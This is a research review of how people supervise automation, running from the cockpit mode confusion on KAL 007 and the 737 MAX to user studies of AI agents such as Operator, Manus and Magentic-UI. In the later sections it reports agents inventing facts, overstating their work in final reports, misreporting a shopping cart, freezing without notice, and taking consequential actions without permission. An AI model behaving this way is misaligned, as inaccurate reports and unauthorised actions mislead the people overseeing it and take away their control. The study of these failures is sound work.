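The first prediction was that most missed errors arise on the evaluation side, if each is classified by where the supervisor's part first went wrong. The pilot cases give this little support. Execution failed first in three of them: the late descent began with an altitude the crew never updated, the pilot's selection at Bangalore did more than the pilot intended, and the procedure in the aborted takeoff lacked a step. Evaluation failed first with the lost glideslope and with VNAV ALT, but researchers arranged both faults, so these cases can't show how often such errors arise on their own. The true proportion is unknown because nobody counted the missed errors on ordinary flights.

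Weak evaluation mattered mainly because it let errors of execution persist. Pilots also still specify a great deal, using a keyboard and a panel, with several ways to carry out each order. People who give an AI agent a task in one sentence specify much less, so the prediction may be more accurate for them.

The second prediction, that supervisors miss uncommanded changes more often than commanded ones, has better support but remains unproven. Uncommanded mode changes were a frequent source of surprise in the survey, and the 747-400 pilots often missed them. But those pilots also often neglected to check their own selections, and no study compared the two kinds of change when they were equally visible. The Bangalore crash also suggests that the prediction should refer to unintended changes rather than uncommanded ones, because the pilot caused the mode change without intending to and so had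 no reason to look for it.

On the 747-400, pilots failed somewhere between perceiving and interpreting, and in the aborted takeoff they failed at specifying. Seven pilots may never have looked at VNAV ALT, and complacency might explain some of those cases. It explains little about the aborted takeoff, where the researchers asked the question directly and trainees with no line experience did about as badly as everyone else. Being out of the loop explains that result no better, since the pilots had not been passively monitoring when the researchers asked.

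Rational refusal is a better explanation when applied to the time it takes to learn the system. Glancing at the mode display takes a moment, but learning what every mode does in every situation takes far longer, and pilots can fly for years with a few familiar methods. They may then not know what they are missing. "I never knew that I did not know this," one pilot said after the simulated flight. The time needed for learning and this lack of awareness explain, better than the two gulfs alone, how such gaps could persist after a thousand hours in glass cockpits.

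## Korean Air Lines Flight 007 and the modelling of mode confusion

In the simulator experiments, pilots lost track of the automation for a few minutes, but in 1983 the crew of a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 did so for more than five hours. Flight 007 left Anchorage for Seoul on 31 August and drifted north of its route into Soviet airspace, where a fighter shot it down near Sakhalin Island. It was 360 miles off course, and all 269 people on board died, as Sayle (1993) recounts in *Closing the File on Flight 007*.

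The crew's error was probably mode confusion, which means believing a system is in one mode when it is in another. Asaf Degani, who has studied such errors in cockpits and cars, worked with colleagues on a way to find them in a design before anyone uses it.

### One heading from Anchorage to Sakhalin

A cockpit switch determined how the autopilot steered. With the switch at HDG, the autopilot held the compass heading the pilots had selected. At INS, it followed a route they had stored in the inertial navigation system, which calculates an aircraft's position from its own motion, without radio beacons.

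The crew took off with the switch at HDG. Two minutes later, air traffic control cleared them to fly direct to Bethel, a beacon in western Alaska, "when able". They turned to a heading of about 245 degrees, roughly towards Bethel, and should then have let the INS take over. Instead, the aircraft held that heading until the attack.

Investigators could not establish this until Russia released the flight recorders. ICAO's *Report of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation* (1993) then ruled out a fault in the inertial navigation system (INS). The INS steers by true north, and the angle between true and magnetic north changed by more than 32 degrees between Anchorage and Sakhalin. An aircraft under INS control would therefore have changed its magnetic heading, even with a faulty INS, but the recorder showed a constant magnetic heading for over five hours.

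ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, concluded that the crew had either left the switch at HDG or turned it to INS when the aircraft was too far from the route for the INS to take control, and that they had failed to notice.

### Armed and active modes

An active mode controls the machine, while an armed mode is one the operator has selected but that takes control only when some condition holds. Until then, the previous mode stays active. On this 747, the INS mode became active only within 7.5 nautical miles of the stored route. If the aircraft never came within that distance, it would continue on its old heading until the pilots noticed or something else intervened, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007* explains.

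Turning the switch could thus have two different results, and a pilot might reasonably believe that the INS was steering when the autopilot was still holding the old heading. A panel showed whether the INS mode was armed or active, but had no indication for heading mode. With the switch at HDG, it showed neither INS state, and while the INS was armed, it did not show which mode was steering. ICAO thought that better displays might have alerted the crew, and noted that most newer aircraft indicate heading mode.

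ICAO's figures make it less likely that the crew turned the switch early. The aircraft passed about 6 nautical miles north of Cairn Mountain, a point on the stored route, which put it within the 7.5-mile range. If the INS had already been armed, it should have taken over there, unless some other condition prevented it. The crew probably turned the switch after passing Cairn Mountain or never turned it.

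### Why the readings looked normal

Even when the aircraft was far from its route, many of the instruments gave ordinary readings. The INS signalled that the aircraft had passed a waypoint when the two drew level, however far apart they were. It calculated the time to the next waypoint along the planned route, not from the aircraft's actual position, so the time ran down to zero as it should. The crew used these figures to make plausible position reports.

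The distance to the next waypoint did come from the aircraft's true position, but at first it was barely wrong. At the start of a leg of 300 nautical miles, an aircraft $x$ miles to one side of the route is

$$d = \sqrt{300^2 + x^2}$$

miles from the next waypoint. For $x = 50$, that is 304 miles, and for $x = 100$ it is 316. The error became much more obvious near the end of the leg, because the distance could never fall below $x$, even as the time ran out.

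Other readings would have shown the error directly. The INS could display the aircraft's distance from its route, and each pilot had an instrument that could show the same deviation as a displaced bar if another switch was set to show it. At Bethel, 49 minutes into the flight, the aircraft was 12 nautical miles too far north, while the INS should have been accurate to within 2 miles for each hour of flight. The airline's procedures required crews to fly over Bethel and check the INS there before crossing the ocean.

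Much later, the crew compared winds by radio with another Korean Air Lines flight, which they believed was four minutes behind on the same route. Flight 007 reported a wind from the south-west at 15 knots, while the other aircraft had a wind from the north-east at 35 knots and was catching up. Asked about the difference, the crew of Flight 007 replied, after a pause, "maybe it can be so." They accepted the discrepancy, although it should have been hard to explain if both aircraft were on the same route and gave them a reason to check their position.

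### Two state machines side by side

Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, show how a designer can look for mode confusion. Their example is Degani's own experience with a car's cruise control. He set it at 40 mph in slow traffic on a rainy night. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at 60 for about ten miles, and forgot that the cruise control was on. On the exit ramp he lifted his foot, expecting the car to keep slowing down. Just below 40 mph, the cruise control took over with a jolt, and he lost control as the car sped into an empty intersection.

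A state machine lists the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The table simplifies Andre and Degani's model of the cruise control.

| State of the machine | Who controls the speed | Events that lead to another state |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Off | Driver | Switch on → 2 |
| 2. On, no speed set | Driver | Press "set speed" → 5 |
| 3. On, speed stored but not engaged | Driver | Press "set speed" or "resume" → 5 |
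| 4. Engaged, but driver is overriding it | Driver | Car slows to the set speed → 5; brake → 3; press "set speed" → 5 |
| 5. Active | Cruise control | Press accelerator → 4; brake → 3 |

Switching off leads back to state 1 from any other state. The change from state 4 to state 5 when the car slows down is automatic. The driver causes all the others by pressing something.

The next step is to write the user's model as a state machine too. Degani got a jolt because he forgot, but a driver who believed that pressing the accelerator cancelled the cruise control would get the same jolt. That driver's model has three states: the system is off (O), the system is on and the driver controls the speed (D), or the system is on and the car controls the speed (C). Switching the system on leads from O to D, and pressing "set speed" leads from D to C. Pressing the accelerator or the brake leads from C back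 to D, and switching the system off always leads to O.

An analyst now runs the two machines together, applying each event to both. If the real machine is in state $s$ and the user's model is in state $q$, an event $e$ produces a new pair:

$$(s, q) \rightarrow (\delta(s,e),\ \gamma(q,e)),$$

where $\delta$ gives the machine's next state and $\gamma$ gives the next state in the user's model. On Degani's drive, the pairs would be as follows.

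| Event | Machine | Driver's model | Same expectation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the system off | 1 | O | Yes |
| Switch on | 2 | D | Yes |
| Press "set speed" at 40 mph | 5 | C | Yes |
| Press accelerator, reach 60 mph | 4 | D | Yes |
| Lift foot, slow to 40 mph | 5 | D | No |

The last pair is mode confusion because the cruise control is holding the speed while the driver believes that nothing is. For the previous ten miles the car had behaved as the driver expected, because the driver does control the speed in state 4, so nothing in that time could have corrected the driver's mistake.

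To find every such conflict, the analyst starts from the first pair, tries every event, writes down each new pair, and repeats this from each new pair until no more appear. Five machine states and three user states allow at most 15 pairs, so the search must end. If the analyst leaves out the "resume" button, the search reaches six pairs, and only (5, D) is a conflict. The search also gives the sequence of events that leads to the conflict, so a designer can reproduce the failure before building the car.

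### What the display has to show

One remedy is to teach drivers a better model, with a separate state for "I control the speed until it drops to 40". The search then no longer finds the conflict, but this only helps drivers who remember having set a speed. Andre and Degani want people to be able to predict what will happen next from the display, without relying on memory.

The driver of Degani's car could not tell state 2 from state 4 by looking at the controls. When the driver lifted their foot, the car kept slowing down in state 2, but in state 4 the cruise control took over at 40 mph. Engineers call a system non-deterministic if the same event in the same state can have more than one result. The cruise control was deterministic to its designers but not to a driver who had only the controls to go by, because even perfect knowledge of the system would not have told the driver which state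 it was in.

This gives a precise test of the gulf of evaluation. If two states look the same but respond differently to the same event, the display lacks information that the user needs. The test also helps in choosing the remedy. A light that showed a stored speed would distinguish state 2 from state 4, but it would also be on in state 3, where the car keeps slowing down, so the light should instead show that the cruise control is engaged.

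Norman's stages can explain the jolt after it happens and suggest that the display was poor. Comparing the state machines also identifies what information is missing and when the driver will need it.

The same method needs three machine states for Flight 007: heading mode active, INS armed and INS active. A crew's simplest model has only two, heading and INS. If the crew turns the switch to INS outside the 7.5-mile range, their model moves to INS, but the machine moves only to INS armed. The search finds this conflict in one step.

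But the 747's panel passes the display test for these three states, because it showed neither INS indication in the first, "armed" in the second and "active" in the third. ICAO still considered the display inadequate. The test counts a missing light as a difference between states just as it counts a lit one, but people easily overlook something missing, as the pilots who lost their glideslope pointer did. A display can therefore pass the test even if its users fail to notice the information it provides.

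### The Boeing 737 MAX

*Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, applied a comparison of models to the aircraft that crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. The analysis, led from NASA's Ames Research Center, concerns the stabilizer, the movable tail surface that pitches the nose up or down. An electric motor moves it on commands from the pilots' thumb switches, the autopilot, a speed system or the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing added to make the MAX handle like the previous 737.

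If the autopilot pushes the nose down by mistake, pulling back on the control column stops the motor. Boeing disabled this cutoff whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS was designed to operate while the pilot was pulling back. Pilots could therefore respond to the same nose-down movement with the same pull, but the motor would stop only if MCAS was not active. Like Degani's cruise control, the system was unpredictable to someone who could not tell which part of it was acting, even though its designers could predict what it would do.

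On the first flight, Lion Air 610, the crew did not know that MCAS existed, so their model had no state for it. A faulty sensor set off a stall warning at takeoff, which shook the captain's control column throughout the flight. Raising the flaps then armed MCAS, which began pushing the nose down. The captain used the thumb switch to counter 21 activations but never told the first officer he was doing so. When the first officer took over, he did not use the switch enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

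Barshi and colleagues think that designers could have dealt with the conflict if they had drawn up such a model in time, for instance by displaying the active mode prominently or by training pilots. This is plausible, but the researchers did their analysis after the accidents, when they already knew which small part of the aircraft to model. The analysis shows that the method can describe a known flaw, which is easier than finding one among all the systems of a new airliner.

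Barshi and colleagues also identify fear as a cause outside the state machines. They point out that the crew's confusion began before MCAS activated, and that fear reduces the working memory people need to reason through an unfamiliar fault. The first officer did not respond when the captain asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, and then had trouble finding the checklist. A crew under this much stress may lose a correct model they learned on the ground.

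### Where the method stops

The search can only be as good as the two models it compares, and the user's model is harder to get right because users differ. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots why an autopilot had done something unexpected. When an aircraft overshot the radio beam to the runway after a sharp turn, 83% of pilots gave only acceptable explanations, compared with 21% when an aircraft missed a height restriction in vertical navigation (VNAV) mode. Flying experience did not predict which pilots would explain the events well. An analyst who models only one typical pilot will therefore miss conflicts that arise for others.

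The model of the machine also has to leave things out. Researchers have since applied formal verification, a set of methods for proving mathematically whether a model has a given property, to many kinds of human–automation interaction. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, describes it as suitable for an "appropriately scaled model" of a system. A proof about such a model applies to the real machine only if the model includes the states that matter.

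An AI agent has no such list of states. Its next action depends on all the text in its context, including the request, the web pages it has read and the results of its earlier steps, and there are too many possible texts to list. No one can write out the table of transitions either, because a small change in wording may change the next action, and many systems also choose among possible outputs at random. The agent can therefore be unpredictable to its designers as well as to its user.

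The software around the agent is more manageable. It has settings with a few possible values, which determine whether the agent may change files or only read them, whether it needs approval before a payment, and whether it is connected to a live database or a test copy. A designer could list these settings, compare them with what users believe and check that the screen distinguishes them. This could reveal, for example, that a live connection looks the same as a test one, but it could not prevent an agent from treating a clearly labelled live system as disposable.

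### A mode change that never happened

Which stage failed first on Flight 007 depends on what the crew did with the switch. If they forgot to turn it, they failed to execute the action. If they turned it when the plane was too far from the route, they misinterpreted the result, taking an armed mode for an active one. Either way, they went more than five hours without perceiving or correctly interpreting the signs that they were off course.

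The flight does not support the second prediction, that supervisors miss uncommanded changes more often than commanded ones, because the autopilot made no uncommanded change of mode. The crew failed to notice that a change they intended, and may have commanded, had not happened, so they had an intention to compare with the aircraft's behaviour. Degani's cruise control fits the prediction better, since the only automatic transition was the one that surprised him, but it is a single anecdote. On Lion Air 610, the captain repeatedly countered an uncommanded movement without understanding its source, so he was able to respond to its effects without having an intention to compare it with.

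The third prediction, that people miss more errors when there is a longer delay between instruction and inspection, has only weak support. Degani forgot about the cruise control in about ten minutes. The pilots of Flight 007 may also have forgotten whether they had turned the switch, but they had the planned route in writing and could have compared it with their position at any time. The evidence that they were off course also grew stronger as the hours passed. The error lasted five hours, but that does not show that delay caused them to miss it.

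Complacency and fatigue explain the crew's failure to notice the error for hours better than the gulfs do. The display made it easier to start the flight in the wrong mode, but the crew could read their distance from the route in miles and had several occasions to do so. ICAO suggested that the pilots, tired after days of long flights across time zones, might have accepted each waypoint signal without making the usual checks. In May 1983, another crew had flown 250 nautical miles off their route in heading mode, past two waypoints, and gave complacency, boredom and fatigue as probable reasons. The effort of checking is a less convincing explanation, because reading a position and comparing it with the flight plan would have taken very little time on a five-hour flight.

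## First-time users directing Operator and Manus

Pilots spend years learning the modes and data formats of a flight management system, whereas an AI agent takes instructions in ordinary sentences. People often claim that this abolishes the gulf of execution, since everyone can already say what they want. OpenAI made this claim in *Introducing Operator* (2025), saying that users could "simply describe the task" and Operator could handle the rest by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. Colleen Seifert and colleagues claim, more carefully, that prompting replaces the gulf of execution with the gulf of envisioning.

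*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) points out that earlier programs that inferred what their users wanted could recognise only a limited range of intentions, such as the plans in a stored library, and that current systems recognise far more. But users still have to give the right instruction, even to a system that accepts almost any. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, first posted in September 2025, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people who had never used an agent try to instruct one.

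### Three tasks and two products

Shome and colleagues reviewed 102 products marketed as AI agents and sorted their advertised uses into three groups: operating other software, creating documents, and finding information or giving advice. They then chose a familiar task for each group. Participants planned a three-day holiday with flights and lodging, made slides for a ten-minute talk, or decided how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

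Each participant did two tasks over Zoom, with 20 minutes for each, while thinking aloud. The interviewer asked what they thought was happening and what they expected next, but generally did not explain the interface. Some used Operator, some used Manus (a general-purpose agent from another company), and some used both. Manus showed a chat, a live view of its computer and a detailed log of its actions. Operator showed a chat with a small preview of its browser, and a pulsing circle while it processed a request. Both agents had a "Take Over" button that let the user control the agent's computer directly.

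The 31 participants were used to typing requests to a machine. Twenty used generative AI daily or almost daily, and 25 had a university degree. Jakob Nielsen argues in *Intent by Discovery* that describing a problem in writing is a serious barrier for people with low literacy, who make up about half the population even in rich countries. A more typical group would probably have had more trouble.

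Nobody did the tasks by hand or with an ordinary chatbot for comparison, because the researchers wanted to find out what goes wrong when people delegate, not whether delegating is better. The study therefore can't show whether agents made these tasks easier or harder, or whether the same problems arise with chatbots.

After each task, participants filled in the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire that gives a score from 0 to 100.

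| Task | Operator | Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday planning | 88.8 | 78.0 |
| Development budget | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| Slide making | 69.8 | 90.6 |

Each score is an average over 9 to 13 people. Only the difference for slides would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for making three comparisons, and even that is uncertain because seven people did the same task with both products, which the statistical test doesn't account for. The scores are also weak evidence of whether people were in control. Participants gave generous ratings even when a task failed, and 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot.

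### Knowing what to ask for

The interviews revealed five barriers. The first was that the agents did not behave as users expected. Many participants did not know what an agent could do or how much detail it needed, so they saw the first prompt as a gamble. Some gave only the first step of the task, meaning to continue from there, but the agent treated that step as the whole job. Others tried to put everything into one perfect prompt. One participant expected to have to supply source material for the slides and was delighted when the agent did the research itself.

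These users had a goal but could not settle on an intention, because a sensible request depends on what the system can do. This fits Norman's explanation that users build their model of a system from what it shows them, since an empty text box shows very little. Operator displayed cards with example tasks, but they disappeared after the first prompt.

Nielsen divides a usable intent into the desired outcome, the constraints on acceptable behaviour, and the limits of what the system may do without asking. Participants had little trouble naming an outcome but found constraints harder to state. Many wanted to choose their own flights because they were weighing frequent-flyer miles, number of stops and time of day against each other and could not easily turn those trade-offs into instructions. With slides, they knew they wanted "better images" but not how to describe them.

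Participants also left out things that seemed too obvious to mention. "It doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it," one said. Another asked for slides about bats and got photographs with hardly any text, which would have suited an expert but not someone who knew little about bats. A third complained that the agent had never asked whether the hotel room should have one bed or two.

A hotel's booking form would have had a field for the beds. Forms are tedious, and the pilots of the 737-300 had a lot of trouble with their formats, but forms also remind people of decisions they need to make. Users who write in plain language don't have to find the right field, but they have to remember everything the fields would have covered. Shome and colleagues add that omissions are more serious with an agent than with a chatbot. An incomplete question to a chatbot may require one more message,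 while an incomplete instruction to an agent can start a long series of actions, some of them irreversible.

### Stepping in midway

Another barrier was that the agents did not adapt to how different people like to work. Some participants wanted to shape every slide and others wanted only the finished deck, but the agents tended to assume that everyone wanted to do as little as possible. Participants also had trouble changing course. One asked the agent to remove a block of text from a slide and thought this took longer than making the other seven slides. Several decided that starting again would be quicker than asking for corrections.

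Two participants wanted a pause or stop button. Manus accepted new instructions while it was working and displayed a message saying so, but some participants missed the message or worried that a new prompt would derail the work. This is the gulf of execution again, later in the task, because participants could easily type a new instruction but could not predict how it would affect work already under way.

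A better first prompt would not have prevented all of this. *How Systems Treat Intent* cites the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's argument that people use plans as a resource and depart from them as circumstances change. Users may not realize that a slide has too much text until they see it, so they can't ask for less in the first prompt. An agent that takes instructions well at the start of a task but badly in the middle therefore leaves much of the gulf of execution open.

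### Following the work and taking over

The agents' communication also burdened users. One participant complained of "almost an overwhelming amount of information", while others wanted progress updates so they could supervise. Both groups could see what the agent had done but had trouble interpreting the logs, because important milestones looked the same as routine steps. Unfamiliar methods made this worse. One participant was surprised that Manus made the slides in HTML, the code used for web pages, and another felt left out when Operator did something similar.

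Operator sometimes gave users too little information to interpret. OpenAI had said that Operator would hand control back when it got stuck, but in the study it usually froze without an error message. Some users did not realise that it had failed, and others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. These users failed to perceive the state of the system, like the pilots who took minutes to notice that their glideslope pointer had vanished.

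The Take Over button caused problems with both execution and evaluation. Operator could not make slides itself, so it repeatedly asked users to take over, sign in to Google Slides and return control. One user thought Operator was asking them to make the slides and complained, "you're throwing the job back at me."

Taking over changes the mode, which is whether the person or the agent is operating the browser. A user who misunderstands a request to take over has misread the state of the system, and so can't work out what to do next. The opposite problem arose when Operator kept going in circles on a website it could not use. The participant watching it later said they should have stepped in, but nothing on the screen had prompted them to.

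### Trust and questions the agent did not ask

The remaining two barriers fit the gulfs less well. One was that agents presumed trust they had not earned. A participant who did not want to share Google account details understood the request and knew how to fulfil it. The reluctance came from a judgement about risk, and neither gulf helps assess whether that judgement was right. A clearer screen might have made the participant more reluctant.

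Agents were also poor at recognising their own limits. Manus recommended courses that did not exist, and the participant who noticed would have preferred it to say "I don't know". Norman's stages can't explain why an agent invents a course, fails to notice that it is stuck, or doesn't ask about the beds, but they help explain the consequences. If the agent asks nothing, the user has to think of every constraint alone, and if it doesn't detect that it is stuck, it can't tell the user.

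Liang, Barik and colleagues (2025) produced a similar list in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*. They group the design questions under user queries, explanations of the agent's activity, user control, and users' mental models and expectations. Queries and control belong mainly to execution, explanations belong to evaluation, and mental models affect both. Trust is not one of the four headings. They drew up the list from eleven existing agents and interviews with eight practitioners, then tested it on 20 people using a mock agent that a researcher secretly operated. Operator was one of the eleven agents, so the agreement between the two studies is not fully independent.

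### What has changed since the study

Some of these findings are about products that no longer exist in the same form. OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT in July 2025. Operator's low score for slides and the confusion over signing in to Google Slides both arose from a weakness that OpenAI had admitted at launch. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the successor could make editable slides and ask for missing details, and users could pause it or request a progress summary. OpenAI has since marked that announcement as outdated. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes a newer agent that also makes slides and lets users decide when it checks in or seeks approval. Manus is still operating, and TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that its founding team is running it again.

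The new features directly address several of the complaints, but they help only if people find them and dare to use them, and users had hesitated to interrupt Manus. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find 6,623 descriptions of agents' failures in Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The share about agents failing to follow instructions or plans, or to adapt to changed circumstances, fell from 31% to 21%. The most common complaint, at 15%, was that an agent kept running without making progress, much as Operator had done.

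Agents still seem to ask too little. The posts contained 276 complaints about agents taking consequential actions without permission and 81 about agents asking unnecessarily. These are counts of complaints on mostly technical forums and don't measure how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users about the same kinds of failure, and the ones those users had met most often were not the ones that dominated Reddit.

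### Plain language and the predictions

Plain language made it easy to make a request, but not to know what to request, state the constraints or change course. Most of the difficulties participants described were therefore in forming an intention and specifying the action, even though the agent carried out most of the steps. This counts somewhat against the first prediction, that most missed errors arise on the evaluation side, but does not refute it, because people thinking aloud can't report errors they haven't noticed. Shome and colleagues recorded problems such as wrong dates and overspent budgets, but did not count how many the participants missed.

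The study did not test the second or third prediction, about uncommanded changes and delay. The complaints about logs give some support to the fourth, that showing progress towards the goal helps more than showing the machine's process. But the two products differed in too many other ways for their scores to settle it.

The fifth prediction, that people who see an error may still fail to correct it if they can't foresee or undo the effect of a correction, had the most support. Participants hesitated to interrupt for fear of losing work. The effort of correction also explains some of the same behaviour, though, since starting again may have been quicker than getting the agent to fix one slide.

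Complacency can't explain much here, because these users had no long run of good results to make them careless. Inexperience is a stronger alternative explanation, since many of the misunderstandings might disappear with a few weeks' practice. But the experienced users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed were still working on their instructions, and changing the prompt was the most common long-term remedy they described, at 36%. After an agent changed more than it was asked to, one user threw the work away and redid it by hand. That user now spells out the limits of each task and reads the actual changes instead of the agent's summary.

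## Checking a web agent's answers: three studies of Magentic-UI

The people who tried Operator and Manus struggled mostly with what to ask for, and nobody counted the mistakes they missed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) did look for such mistakes. It reports three studies, with 12 participants each, of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that works in a web browser. In two of the studies, participants only had to decide whether a finished answer was right, which isolates the gulf of evaluation better than any of the cases so far.

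### A plan, a browser and a long trace

Magentic-UI turns a request into a plan, which the user can edit before the agent starts. While the agent works, the user can watch its browser live, take over the controls, send messages or switch to another task. The agent asks for approval before it does anything irreversible. Its trace describes every action in text and briefly summarizes each group of actions. Clicking an action opens the matching screenshot. When the agent finishes, it writes an answer and a summary of how it got there.

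*Magentic-UI* (2025), the paper that introduced the system, gives several reasons for the editable plan. Users can add what they know about the task, and some plan better than the agent. Agreeing on a plan should also let them monitor the agent less closely afterwards, which is safe only if a good plan usually leads to good work.

Most of a trace is of little use to someone checking the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs of another web agent step by step. An average run had about 12 steps, but only three helped to verify the answer. The others were mostly page loading, scrolling, dead ends and failed clicks.

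### Pizza, tuna and aquarium tickets

For the first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited employees of a large technology firm who knew about agents but had never used Magentic-UI. Each participant ran three tasks at once: adding a Hawaiian pizza to an online order, listing every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Working together, participants and the agent got the pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe list wrong in five of ten, and the aquarium savings wrong in ten of twelve.

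The aquarium task involved two adults and two children, aged five and two, who would visit four times in a year. If $a$, $y$ and $t$ are the daily prices for an adult, the five-year-old and the two-year-old, and $P$ is the cost of the passes, the family saves

$$4(2a + y + t) - P.$$

In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price $y$ and used an estimate. An estimate \$5 too high makes the saving \$20 too high, but the result still looks like an ordinary sum of money. Three of the six users noticed the estimate, but none of those three got the correct answer.

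The request also didn't specify the day of the visit or whether the family lived in Washington, and prices depended on both. Of the three participants who noticed that prices varied by day, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. For the Seattle Children's Museum, the agent consistently made the opposite assumption. The museum listed all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's site had a box for residents to tick, so the agent's assumption apparently depended on the website's design.

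The estimated price and the residency assumption are failures at different gulfs. The request contained everything the agent needed to look up the youth price, so the user's first failure there was one of evaluation. But only the user knew where the family lived, and leaving that out of the request was a failure of execution. The researchers treated the agent's default choices as correct unless a participant had asked for something else, so their count of wrong results leaves out many execution failures like this one.

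In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent did not scroll down to the recipes in the appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible. In the one failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

An agent's report on its own work can be an unreliable record of what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the recorded actions in 5,851 coding sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. As agents departed further from their original plans, their reports also resembled those plans more closely relative to the work actually done. If web agents do the same, someone who reads only the report is most likely to be misled when the agent has not followed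 its plan.

Many participants looked mainly at the final result and investigated only if something in it seemed odd. Others had doubts but did not act on them. One said, "I'm just gonna trust it," after noticing that the agent had not used the aquarium's official website and remarking that this rather defeated the point.

### Approving a plan

Letting users edit a plan might protect against such errors, because they think about the task before the agent starts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether working on a plan makes people better judges of it. The researchers gave 248 online participants six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5 in a simulated environment. About half the participants could edit its plans and the others had to accept them. Everyone then said whether they trusted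 each plan to produce the right outcome.

He and colleagues call trust calibrated when someone trusts a flawless plan or distrusts a flawed one. On average, about 50% of judgements were calibrated, with or without editing. Depending on the job and the group, the rate was between 75% and 97% where the assistant's original plan was flawless, but only 3% to 27% where it was flawed. Participants trusted most plans, good or bad, and being able to edit them made no consistent difference.

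One of the jobs was to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The assistant's plan put both transactions in a single step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it left one of them out. A tutorial had explained this rule, and users who could edit the plan could have fixed it by splitting the step, but only 10% to 13% of them ended up with the right result. The plan mentioned everything the user had asked for, and only someone who remembered the one-action rule could see its flaw. Norman thought people need a good model of the system in situations like this.

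Editing could also make a plan worse. The alarm plan started with a perfect score of 5 out of 5, but after participants had worked on it, its average score was 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in another.

Even when the plan was flawless, 235 of 717 jobs had the wrong outcome, and in nearly half of those 235 the assistant had entered a wrong value, such as a date or an amount. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5 and should fail less often. But approving a plan still gives the user no evidence about the values the agent will enter later, so approval is a weak reason to monitor the agent less.

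### Three summaries of the trace

After finding the full trace cumbersome, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three ways to summarize it. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A summary with citations explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with ticks beside those the agent had met. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying a museum membership did not want to bring guests.

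Twelve participants, eight of them from the first study, judged finished answers to research questions from AssistantBench, a standard set of time-consuming web tasks. With each type of summary they saw two wrong answers and one correct one, and they could always open the full trace.

| Summary | Right judgements on wrong answers | Right judgements on correct answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
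| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so the best and worst summaries differ by six judgements. Each summary came with its own questions, and the flowchart's may have been harder. The extra two minutes people spent on the specification may also have helped them find errors.

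Participants' opinions did not closely match these results. On average they liked the specification best, but those who ranked the displays by how much they helped with checking put the full trace first because it had the most detail.

### Why a sensible process persuades

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. "I think I could follow a similar process as it did," one wrote. A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows what kinds of steps the agent took but not how well it carried them out. If an agent opens the right website, finds the right list and then reads only the top half, its flowchart will look the same as if it had read the whole list. One participant pointed out that a flowchart exposes an error only when an entire step rests on a wrong assumption.

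This is another form of Norman's problem of level. The participant finds that the agent's method matches the one they would have used and concludes that the answer is right. But the mistake is in the details of one step, which the participant has not checked.

Participants also accepted wrong answers because the screen showed supporting evidence. Some did not open all the screenshots behind a claim, and some believed they had checked thoroughly when they had not.

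Errors of omission are especially hard to see. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to each read one example of an AI model's reasoning about a moral situation and say whether it contained an error. When the researchers had inserted a contradiction, 69% reported an error, and 66% did when they had inserted an invented detail. Only 39% did when an important step had been removed, compared with 16% when the reasoning was sound. The study tested moral reasoning rather than web tasks, but the agent that never scrolled down to the recipes made the same kind of mistake. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies seemed to understand the problem, since several asked to see what the agent had looked for and failed to find.

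Explanations in general may persuade people in the same way a sensible process does. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI model's answers, half of which were wrong. They conclude that both the model's reasoning and explanations written afterwards persuade people that an answer is right, whether or not it is.

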